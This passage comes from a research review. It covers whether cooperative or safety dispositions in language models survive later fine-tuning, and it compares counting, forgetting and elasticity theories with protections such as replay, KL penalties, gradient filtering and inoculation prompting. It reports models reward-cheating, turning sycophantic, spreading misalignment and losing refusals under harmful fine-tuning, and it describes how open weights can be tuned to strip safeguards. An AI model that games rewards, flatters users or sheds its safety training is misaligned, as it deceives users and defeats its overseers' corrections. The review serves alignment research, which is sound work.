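| 1,000 | 1,001/1,102 | 0.91 |

The disposition reverses when the totals for the two actions are equal, at *n* = *h* + *b* − *a*. If the starting counts are equal, reversal takes as many payoff exposures as there were prosocial exposures.

The learner matches its choices to the frequency of rewards instead of always taking the action that has been rewarded more often. Brennan and colleagues derive this from a model of selection in which many copies of an agent face the same situation, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task action 80% of the time and the conduct action the other 20%, a copy that always takes the task action succeeds 80% of the time, while one that takes it 80% of the time succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8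 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if every copy always takes the task action, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A population that splits 80 to 20 between the two actions grows fastest in the long run.

This describes a developer who keeps and copies whichever agents did well. It applies less naturally to ordinary reinforcement learning, which pushes a single model towards the action with the highest expected reward.

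### Why the first violation comes so early

After 100 conduct exposures, an evaluator who checks one decision per later exposure has a 1 in 102 chance of seeing a violation at the first check, 2 in 103 at the second and 3 in 104 at the third. These chances rise almost linearly, so their sum grows with the square of the number of checks. If *h* is the number of conduct exposures, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* checks is roughly e^(−*n*²/2*h*), which falls to one half when *n* is about 1.18 times the square root of *h*. For *h* = 100, that takes about 12 later exposures, at which point the learner still follows the rule almost 90% of the time.

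With 100 copies acting at once, the chance of at least one violation at the first exposure is 63%, before payoff training has had any effect.

The square root depends on the learner mixing its actions. A learner that always took the action with the higher count would always follow the rule until reversal and then break it every time. Brennan and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which agents that refuse a rewarded task still leave some copies. The best learner in that case follows the rule without exception until its estimate of the reward frequency passes a threshold, and the first violation comes after a number of exposures proportional to *h*. Such a learner would be safer for longer but would give less warning of the reversal.

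### A learner that forgets

The learner resists reversal only because it weighs every past exposure equally. Brennan and colleagues compare it with one that moves its probability of following the rule a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new result. Each reward for the task multiplies that probability by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, even a learner that starts out certain to follow the rule does so with probability 0.9 after one such reward, 0.81 after two and 0.48 after seven.

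| Learner | Earlier conduct exposures | Exposures to reversal | Median exposures to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets (λ = 0.1) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets (λ = 0.1) | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

For the learner that forgets, increasing conduct exposures from 10 to an unlimited number delays reversal by only two exposures. Forgetting helps when standards change, because the learner soon adapts to the new ones. It also makes bad habits easy to remove.

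### Building in a stronger rule

A developer could also make the learner resistant from the start by giving it a large starting count for conduct. With *b* = 10,000 and 100 conduct exposures, reversal takes 10,099 exposures, and the median first violation comes after 119. A learner that instead starts out 99% sure that people never reward the task in that situation rarely violates the conduct until it sees the task rewarded. A single reward disproves the belief, and the learner then behaves as if it had never held it, so reversal still takes 100 exposures and the first violation still comes after 12.

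Only an absolute prohibition withstands any amount of later training, which also means that later training can't correct it if it was wrong. A ban on defecting against a partner who has just cooperated might be reasonable, but a ban on all defection would leave the model open to exploitation.

### Tests on small neural networks

Neural networks don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether they behave like either learner. The researchers used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and 144 simulated situations. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded the task. They first trained each network on every situation about 139 times with rewards based on people's judgements, then about 21 times in a sandbox, an environment that rewarded only the task.

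Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. They trained for the same number of updates either with full replay, on random samples from their whole history, or without replay, on only the newest observation. After the sandbox phase, the network with full replay broke the rule with probability 0.12 in the 60 situations, close to the counting rule's prediction of 0.135. Without replay, the probability had passed 0.97 after only 3.5 sandbox exposures per situation.

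They also varied the amount of earlier training and made the sandbox phase twice as long as the first phase. Each cell below shows the number of exposures until reversal, followed by the median number until the first violation.

| Earlier exposures per situation | Counting rule | Network with full replay | Network without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 / 5 | 15 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| 139 | 139 / 14 | 129 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
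| 1,389 | 1,389 / 44 | 1,197 / 48 | 1 / 2 |

The close match between the counting rule and full replay is not very surprising, because a network that learns to predict rewards from its complete history estimates the same frequencies that the counting learner calculates. At the end of the 21 sandbox exposures, about 87% of the data the network sampled still came from the first phase. The test therefore shows what happens when a developer keeps training on all the old rewards, which is very different from a customer fine-tuning a model on payoffs alone. When replay was limited to the latest 2,000 observations, about 14 per situation, the network responded to the sandbox roughly 20 times as fast as with full replay.

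Brennan and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their own action matched the one the environment had rewarded. These networks learned to take one action with near certainty. Full replay preserved this habit, and the networks still broke the rule at most 0.01% of the time after the sandbox phase. Without replay, they broke it every time after ten exposures.

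That stability may be misleading. Conduct still had a large majority in the replayed record, so it remained the action most likely to earn a reward. A long enough sandbox phase would have given the task a majority, and the network might then have switched abruptly, but the runs with a longer sandbox didn't include these networks. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of prosocial and selfish rewards could similarly cooperate almost perfectly until the selfish rewards outweighed the prosocial ones.

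A high reward could also break the habit without further training. In training, a task was worth at most 3 units. When Brennan and colleagues offered 6 units in situations where people never reward the task, the reinforcement-learning network with full replay broke the rule 69% of the time, and the one without replay broke it 83% of the time. The networks that predicted rewards from the same inputs broke it 8% to 9% of the time. Cooperation that survives later training at ordinary stakes should therefore also be tested at higher stakes.

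### Selfish training first

Under the counting rule, prosocial training takes as many exposures to reverse selfish training as selfish training takes to reverse prosocial training, but making defection rare takes far more exposures after selfish training than without it. After *n* selfish exposures and then *m* prosocial ones, the probability of defecting is (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *b* + *n* + *m*). With *a* = *b* = 1, a new learner needs 98 prosocial exposures to reach a 1% defection rate, while a learner that has had 100 selfish exposures needs 9,998.

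The small networks showed the same contrast. Brennan and colleagues gave them about 14 sandbox exposures per situation and then about 139 in the human environment. With full replay, the prediction network still broke the rule about 10% of the time, as the counting rule predicts. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 observations, before the network had seen most of the 144 situations again. Replay can therefore preserve selfishness as well as cooperation, so a developer correcting a selfish model would want to leave the selfish data out of the replay.

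Tennant and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison, because its selfish and moral phases were equally long. A learner that counted both phases equally would defect half the time. Their model instead ended up playing much like models trained only on moral rewards, which looks more like forgetting than counting. Forgetting is also what one would expect, since the training switched rewards completely and replayed nothing from the earlier phase.

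### Elasticity and data compression

Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which a model gives probability *p*, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a dataset better is therefore the same as training it to compress that dataset into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and Ji and colleagues argue that it compresses the larger dataset better.

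Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, then a smaller alignment dataset, then a still smaller set of new data. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. As the new data grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes *k* times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of fine-tuning should disturb the alignment on the order of a thousand times more than it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining.

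Ji and colleagues compare the effect of later training to a force stretching two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so later training changes what the model learned from the large pretraining dataset much less than what it learned from the smaller alignment dataset. They call this property *elasticity*. It includes *resistance*, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound*, in which a more deeply aligned model returns to that behaviour faster when later training opposes the alignment.

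The theorem compares two datasets of given sizes. It does not establish rebound, because it does not show that adding alignment data speeds up the return. The spring analogy suggests the opposite, since more alignment data would make the alignment spring stiffer. Bach and colleagues instead explain rebound by proposing that deeper alignment moves the model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger restoring force. This explanation treats the model as one spring stretched further, and it needs its own evidence.

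The theorem is also weak as a theory of later training because it treats all the data as one pool, so the order of training makes no difference. Its compression measure subtracts the code length from a constant, so a larger value means better compression, but Ji and colleagues contradict this definition by interpreting a rise as worse compression. The claim that new data damages alignment therefore depends mainly on their experiments.

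### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on each of three datasets, saving three checkpoints from each run. They then trained each checkpoint on the answers that the other checkpoints from the same run gave to new prompts. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when a later checkpoint learned from an earlier one's answers than in the other direction. For Llama2-7B on the Alpaca dataset, training the third checkpoint on the first's answers gave a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.235 for the reverse. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

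A lower loss is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the two directions used different answers. If an earlier checkpoint generates more predictable text, any model will have a lower loss on it. Training a third, unrelated model on both sets of answers would show how much of the difference in loss comes from the text itself.

The rebound experiment is more directly relevant to depth. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were positive and negative film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more good training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a few bad examples and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. The paper reports these results only in graphs, without exact figures.

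Models given extra good training end up lower than models without it, which is striking because it means the extra training did harm. A steeper decline alone would be unsurprising, since a model that starts higher has further to fall.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, and it still appeared in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order of training on film reviews, with negative reviews before positive ones, and found the same pattern, so rebound is not specific to bad behaviour.

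### A later test in which depth made little difference

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for varying numbers of steps and then on unsafe ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the models quickly returned to their original level of safety however long the first phase had lasted. Models trained first on harmful advice and then on good advice, including Qwen3-8B, recovered just as readily. Longer initial training neither made its effects more durable, as the counting model predicts, nor made the models return faster, as elasticity predicts.

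The variety of the earlier training mattered more. Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using one fixed sentence, ten similar sentences, ordinary varied refusals, or refusals in ten different styles. When models were compared at the same level of safety, those with less varied training lost that safety faster. This also happened when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. The Alpaca result is better evidence of a pull back towards earlier behaviour than results from training on unsafe answers, because that training teaches the unsafe behaviour directly.

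Their theory splits the effect of supervised fine-tuning into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current distribution of answers. In the simplest case, where an answer is one token and training on one answer doesn't affect the others, the rebound force is

−*S* × *C*(good) + (1 − *S*) × *C*(bad)

Here, *S* is the probability of a good answer. *C* is calculated separately for good and bad answers, and measures how concentrated each group is by summing the squared probabilities of the answers within that group. It is 1 if the group has only one possible answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time and has ten equally likely bad answers. With one good answer, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten equally likely good answers, it is −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

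If this carries over to cooperation, training a model to answer with a single label is close to the least durable way to instill it. Training the model to cooperate in varied words and settings should make cooperation last longer than training it on many more repetitions of the same move. But Huang and colleagues derived their equations for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the theory may not hold for reinforcement learning or commercial-scale training.

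Even after unsafe training had returned safety to its original level, models with a longer first phase of safety training relearned it faster. Huang and colleagues also measured the probability that Gemma-2-2B still assigned to the safe answers it had first been trained on. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 before any safety training. It was −1.15 after unsafe training had undone 128 steps of safety training, and −1.04 after it had undone 1,024 steps. Harmful behaviour also returned faster when a repaired model was trained on harmful advice again. A developer who trains selfishness out of a model should therefore expect it to return quickly if the model is rewarded for selfishness again.

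### Where the theories disagree

One source of disagreement is whether pretraining counts as experience. The counting model's examples mostly start with one exposure on each side, as if the learner were new. An alternative example could count pretraining as 1,000 exposures, followed by 400 prosocial exposures.

| Exposures from pretraining, selfish and cooperative | Defection after prosocial training | Payoff exposures to reversal |
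|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 43% | 200 |
| 500 and 500 | 36% | 400 |
| 400 and 600 | 29% | 600 |

Cooperation takes more training to instil than to undo if pretraining favours selfishness, much as elasticity predicts, and less if pretraining favours cooperation. But in every row, each additional prosocial exposure still delays reversal by one exposure. Adding pretraining to the counts can therefore explain resistance, but not the claim that more deeply trained models revert faster.

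Memory explains more of the difference. Without replay, later training doesn't use the old data, which affects the model only through its existing weights. Huang and colleagues found that depth made little difference, which is close to how a learner that forgets would behave. GPT-4o also lost its inherited reciprocity after 400 examples, which is hard to explain if a learner counts every example equally. Either some examples count far more than others, or the model doesn't keep this kind of cumulative record.

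The theories also differ on whether unrelated training can change a disposition. The basic counting learner keeps separate counts for each situation, so training on programming can't affect how it treats a partner. In the elasticity theorem, any new data can disturb the alignment. Refusals weaken after fine-tuning on ordinary requests, which the separate counts can't explain.

Base models differ widely in how often they cooperate, so a pull towards pretraining could work for or against cooperation. If a base model really does cooperate, elasticity predicts that payoff training will meet resistance and that its effects will wear off during later, unrelated training. Experimenters therefore need to measure how often the base model cooperates, varying the labels and their order, before treating a fall in cooperation as evidence for either theory.

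### An experiment with both training orders

Brennan and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a test on an open language model. The model would act as an agent on tasks where completing the goal conflicts with a rule. In one environment, human evaluators would decide which action to reward. In the other, a sandbox, only finishing the task would be rewarded. Some models would train in the human-evaluated environment first and others in the sandbox first, with phases of different lengths.

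The experiment would compare supervised learning with reinforcement learning, and training on current data alone with training that replays the full history. The number of updates and the batch size would stay the same, so more training could not explain a difference. For each model, the researchers would record how quickly violations increase during sandbox training, when the first violation and the reversal occur, and how much human feedback it takes to undo the sandbox training. They would also raise the value of the task beyond its range in training to see whether a large enough reward can cause a violation.

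Two more tests concern protection. One would penalize KL divergence from the model as it was after the human phase, which Brennan and colleagues expect to slow the later change. The other would count violations as exposures increase, to see whether they keep accumulating or almost stop, as they would under a strict prohibition.

Varying the length of the first phase would distinguish the theories. With ten times as much prosocial training, the counting rule predicts that reversal will take about ten times as much payoff training, while elasticity predicts a smaller increase. If the model forgets, the amount of payoff training needed should hardly change.

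An experiment on cooperation would also have to control the partner, because in the counting model the action that earns a reward doesn't depend on what the learner did earlier. This fits payoff training against a partner that always cooperates, but not against Tit-for-tat, where defecting in one round lowers the payoff in the next. A first version should therefore use a partner that never retaliates. Adding a third phase that returns to the prosocial reward would show whether the language model relearns cooperation faster than it first learned it, as the results of Huang and colleagues suggest it should.

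## Methods for keeping a disposition through later training

Replaying old experience protected a learned rule in small neural networks. Developers of language models have tried replay and several other protections, mostly to keep models refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Whether a protection can help depends partly on who does the later training. A developer who wants to keep a model cooperative can change the data, the reward or the training method, and a company that runs a fine-tuning service can do the same for customers who don't care whether the model cooperates. Someone who downloads the weights and wants to remove the cooperation can skip any protection that has to be applied during the later training.

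| Method | What the later trainer has to do | Tried on cooperation in social dilemmas? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mix in earlier examples | No known test |
| KL penalty | Keep the cooperative model for comparison | Used in game training, but not tested as a protection |
| Sample selection | Measure how strongly each example would change the weights | No known test |
| Norm in the reward | Keep scoring the norm | Yes, in Tennant and colleagues' game |
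| Training prompts | Add an instruction during training | No known test |
| Modification-resistant weights | Nothing | No known test |

### Mixing earlier examples into later training

Developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so others usually can't reuse it in later training. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each of four open models write its own safety questions and answers instead. They used another model to find the unsafe answers and replaced these with safe ones. They then fine-tuned the four models on mathematics, medicine and other subjects, with the safety examples making up 10% of the data.

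Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, including the safety examples in training reduced the share of harmful answers on safety tests from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral. Accuracy on the new task usually dropped by less than 1 percentage point, but Mistral lost 9 points on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to and 4 on medical questions.

Most of Llama's improvement came from the corrected answers. When Fang and colleagues replayed the model's own answers without correcting or filtering them, 5.9% of its later answers were harmful, almost as many as with no replay. The corrected examples taught Llama something new, so the fall to 0.6% overstates how well replay preserves what a model has already learned.

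Adding more examples did not always help. Raising their share from 10% to 30% increased Llama's harmful answers on one test from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on mathematics. Replacing the self-written examples with a public safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised Llama's average rate of harmful answers to 31.6%, far above the rate with no replay. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Too many cooperation examples might similarly make a model keep giving to partners who exploit it.

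The choice of examples also matters. *DataRx* (2026) found that examples a model had previously answered unsafely protected it better than examples it already answered safely. The examples also need to resemble the situations where the behaviour is at risk. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models learned conduct that was acceptable in research and then applied it where privacy mattered. Adding general safety data did not reliably prevent this, even at four times the amount of new training data. A purchasing agent would therefore probably need examples of fair purchasing, since general conversations about fairness might have little effect on how it buys.

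These studies don't show how much replay would be needed to preserve cooperation, because their new tasks mostly didn't reward harmful answers. In Tennant and colleagues' game, by contrast, rewarding the model's own score favours defecting by 1 point, while rewarding the joint total favours cooperating by 2. Suppose a share *q* of the training rounds rewards the joint total and the rest reward the model's own score. Cooperating then earns more on average if 2*q* > 1 − *q*, so more than a third of the rounds would have to reward the joint total.

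Supervised fine-tuning could require an even larger share of cooperative examples. A model trained on 10% cooperative and 90% selfish answers to the same prompt would learn to cooperate about 10% of the time. If the cooperative examples had recognizably different prompts, a small share might preserve cooperation, but perhaps only in situations that resemble those prompts.

### Staying close to the earlier model

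A KL penalty resists good and bad changes alike. Take a model that cooperates 95% of the time and now earns *g* points more by defecting. If training continues until the penalized reward can't rise any further, the odds of defecting are

*P*(defect) / *P*(cooperate) = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^(*g*/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. The same formula describes learning a useful skill. The table assumes that defecting earns 1 extra point, and that using a new skill, which the model at first does 5% of the time, earns 3.

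| Penalty strength (*β*) | Defects | Uses the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 96% |
| 1 | 13% | 51% |
| 2 | 8% | 19% |

A strength of 0.5 works fairly well here, but only because the skill earns more than defecting. If both earned 1 point, the two columns would be identical, and no penalty could allow the skill while preventing defection. The right strength also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) used a strength of 10 in one experiment to make the trade-off visible, because strengths of 0.1 and 1 made almost no difference.

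Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice, then checked whether the bad behaviour spread to general questions. They also tested whether each protection let the model learn a harmless but unfamiliar task, arithmetic with the meanings of symbols such as + and × swapped. The first two columns below are averages over the four kinds of bad training, and the last is an average over the three versions of the arithmetic task. Each result comes from a single run.

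| Protection | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Correct on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% ordinary examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 34% |
| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% |

The penalty kept the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. It did no such harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen, so the harm varies with the task. The selected examples, which excluded refusals, were those that misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did. They stopped nearly all of the spread without impairing the new learning.

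However, the added examples had no effect on bad answers in the subject the model was trained on. If the same holds for cooperation, a small amount of replay could keep a model fair elsewhere while it learns to defect in the game that rewards defection. The KL penalty cut bad answers in the trained subject by almost half, so it is closer to what a developer would want for preserving cooperation in that game.

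The KL penalty did less well in other tests. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a series of harmless tasks, the penalty hardly changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded. It lowered the share from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and raised it slightly for Qwen3-4B. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty, so the penalty may have to stay in place through every later stage.

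Applying the KL penalty only to prompts that concern the behaviour worth keeping can reduce how much it interferes with new learning. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for stopping a model trained on bad medical advice from behaving badly in other areas, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data was not enough. A KL penalty computed on them worked better than the more complex methods, although every method sacrificed some learning to preserve good behaviour.

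*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that when safety data is scarce, penalizing a model for departing from its earlier behavior works better than training it to imitate safe answers. With ten safety examples, the paper's KL-based method gave a harm score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for imitation. A company could similarly apply the penalty to bargaining prompts while training its agent to read invoices. This would not help if the new task were itself bargaining, because the penalty and the reward would then apply to the same decisions.

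Piche and colleagues used a KL penalty in their negotiation games, as Tennant and colleagues did in theirs, but neither group compared different penalty strengths to see how much cooperation each preserved. This comparison would be easy to add to either experiment.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues also developed a protection that needs no safety examples. It calculates each new example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the model's weights. The model then trains only on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median in size. They tested this on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

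| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, standard training | Random selection | Selection by gradient | Task accuracy, standard → gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1% → 60.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5% → 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% → 58.1% |

Random selection also helped, but selection by gradient helped much more. Limiting the size of every update instead lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 31.2%, so choosing examples mattered more than limiting update size. Selection by gradient reduces accuracy only slightly but adds 51% to the computation. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but reduced task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

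Whether this filter would protect cooperation depends on how common selfish examples are. For a model that chooses between two moves and cooperates 95% of the time, an example of defection has a gradient about 19 times as large as an example of cooperation. If few examples show defection, the filter would probably remove them, which could help in a case like the fairness charter, where 2% of the examples were enough to turn a model towards profit. If most examples show defection, however, the median gradient is itself large, and the filter would keep the defections and discard the cooperation.

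### Keeping the norm in the reward

A developer who controls the reward can avoid the conflict by never rewarding payoff alone. Tennant and colleagues did this by combining the game payoff with the deontological penalty. This is the only one of the methods that researchers have tried on cooperation in a social dilemma, and it preserved only what the norm covered. The penalty also has to exceed what the model can gain by breaking the norm, so their 3-point penalty would be too small in a game where exploiting a cooperator earned 4 extra points.

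Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour on a larger scale. Their trait conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The model did significantly worse than a model without this training on only 3 of 53 evaluations. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the ten. A developer who wants to preserve fairness may therefore need to reward it explicitly, rather than only include conversations where it matters.

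The standard mixture was not designed to reward unfairness, so 5% might not be enough for an agent that also earns more by exploiting its partners. Rewarding fair deals also costs the business more directly than replay does, because an agent trained this way will sometimes pay more than one rewarded only for low prices.

### Prompts that keep a narrow habit narrow

A developer may want a model to be selfish in one setting, such as an auction, but not elsewhere. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then removes the instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works because the instruction makes the behaviour more likely from the start, which reduces the pressure for training to change how the model acts without it. The paper tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning.

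In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, telling Qwen2.5-7B during training that it was an evil assistant reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 11.5%. This instruction worked much better on a version with 32 billion parameters, and it didn't stop a smaller model from learning mathematics through reinforcement learning. Strengthening an "evil" activity pattern inside the model during training was more effective than this instruction in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model's accuracy reached only 66% or 38%, depending on the strength, compared with 91% after normal training.

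Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards. Its theory also shows how a wanted trait can fail to carry over from the training prompt to ordinary use.

Later work found further problems with inoculation prompting. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that using one fixed prompt can make both good and bad traits depend on features of that prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour can return with some later prompts. Its method replaces the instruction with temporary additional weights, but the basic version preserves less of what the developer wanted the model to learn. The method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) prepares the model at an earlier stage, but it did less well than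 inoculation prompting.

In payoff training, the instruction might be "in this exercise, care only about your own points". Tennant and colleagues' prompt already asked for the highest score, which may have had a similar effect. One could test whether such an instruction keeps selfishness from spreading by training two copies of a model on payoffs, one with the instruction and one without, and then testing both in the Dictator Game. The method isn't meant to preserve cooperation in the training game, where the developer has chosen to train selfish play.

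### Later trainers who do not share the goal

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add replay or a penalty to every customer's training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several such methods for a provider that controls the training procedure but not the data. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores safety prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave each possible next token. Later training then minimizes

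new-task loss + *λ* × (current scores − stored scores)²

where *λ* sets how much the stored behaviour counts. This combines replay with a comparison to the earlier model. It led to fewer harmful answers than the other methods while preserving performance on the new task, both when the customer's data was harmless and when it included harmful examples.

The tests with harmful examples most closely resemble the case of a customer who trains an agent on selfish deals. However, a provider can be fairly confident that customers have no legitimate need for harmful answers, whereas a retailer may have good reason to want a tougher negotiator. Strong protection would stop that retailer from getting what it paid for. A more realistic goal for a commercial service is probably to limit selfishness to the customer's own task, which weaker protection might do.

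Once the weights are public, the developer has no control over later training and can only try to make the weights harder to change. Some methods simulate harmful fine-tuning during the original safety training and adjust the weights so that later fine-tuning of this kind does less damage. It is hard to tell how well these methods work, because researchers have tested them against different kinds of tampering and measured the results differently. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and provides a common test, which it used to test 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering.

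*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removed text on dangerous biology from the pretraining data. The resulting models appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Filtering works here because the model lacks knowledge that is hard to acquire. Selfish play requires no such knowledge, since any model that understands the Prisoner's Dilemma already knows how to defect. A developer can't filter out the ability to be selfish without also removing the ability to recognize and respond to selfish partners.

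### Protecting selfishness by mistake

Most of these methods protect whatever disposition the model has when they are applied. If a model has already learned to be selfish, they can make prosocial training less effective. Suppose a model defects 95% of the time and is then trained to maximize the players' combined reward, which is 2 points higher if it cooperates. With a KL penalty of strength 1 toward the selfish reference model, it would still defect 72% of the time. Replay data written by the model itself would contain selfish deals, and a gradient filter could discard the occasional example of cooperation as too disruptive.

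*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a related problem, found in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly across different prompts, formats or samples, usually by training it on its own answers. It appeals to developers because it needs few human-written examples. Africa and Mani first trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

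The effect depended on the type of misbehaviour. Cheating to earn a high reward decreased in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy, which in this test meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer, decreased in only 25%. One method that made the model's internal activity more consistent reduced cheating by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the cheating took many forms. Training models on their own answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, but having them revise each answer before training increased it by 8 points. The increase was large in base Llama models and close to zero in instruction-tuned ones, so ordinary post-training may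 partly protect against it.

A model that always defects behaves the same way whatever its partner does, so consistency training might strengthen the habit, much as it strengthened sycophancy. A more skilful selfish strategy, which cooperates until it would gain more by defecting, varies more between situations and could respond differently. Africa and Mani tested neither strategy and did not try to correct the models after consistency training. Their results show that this training can make bad behaviour more common, but not how much harder the behaviour then is to remove.

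The order of training therefore affects which protections make sense. Tennant and colleagues apparently did not protect the earlier selfish strategy during the moral phase. Adding protections between the two phases could have made that strategy much harder to unlearn. Similarly, if a developer protects unconditional cooperation and later finds that partners exploit it, the protection will make it harder to teach the model to retaliate.
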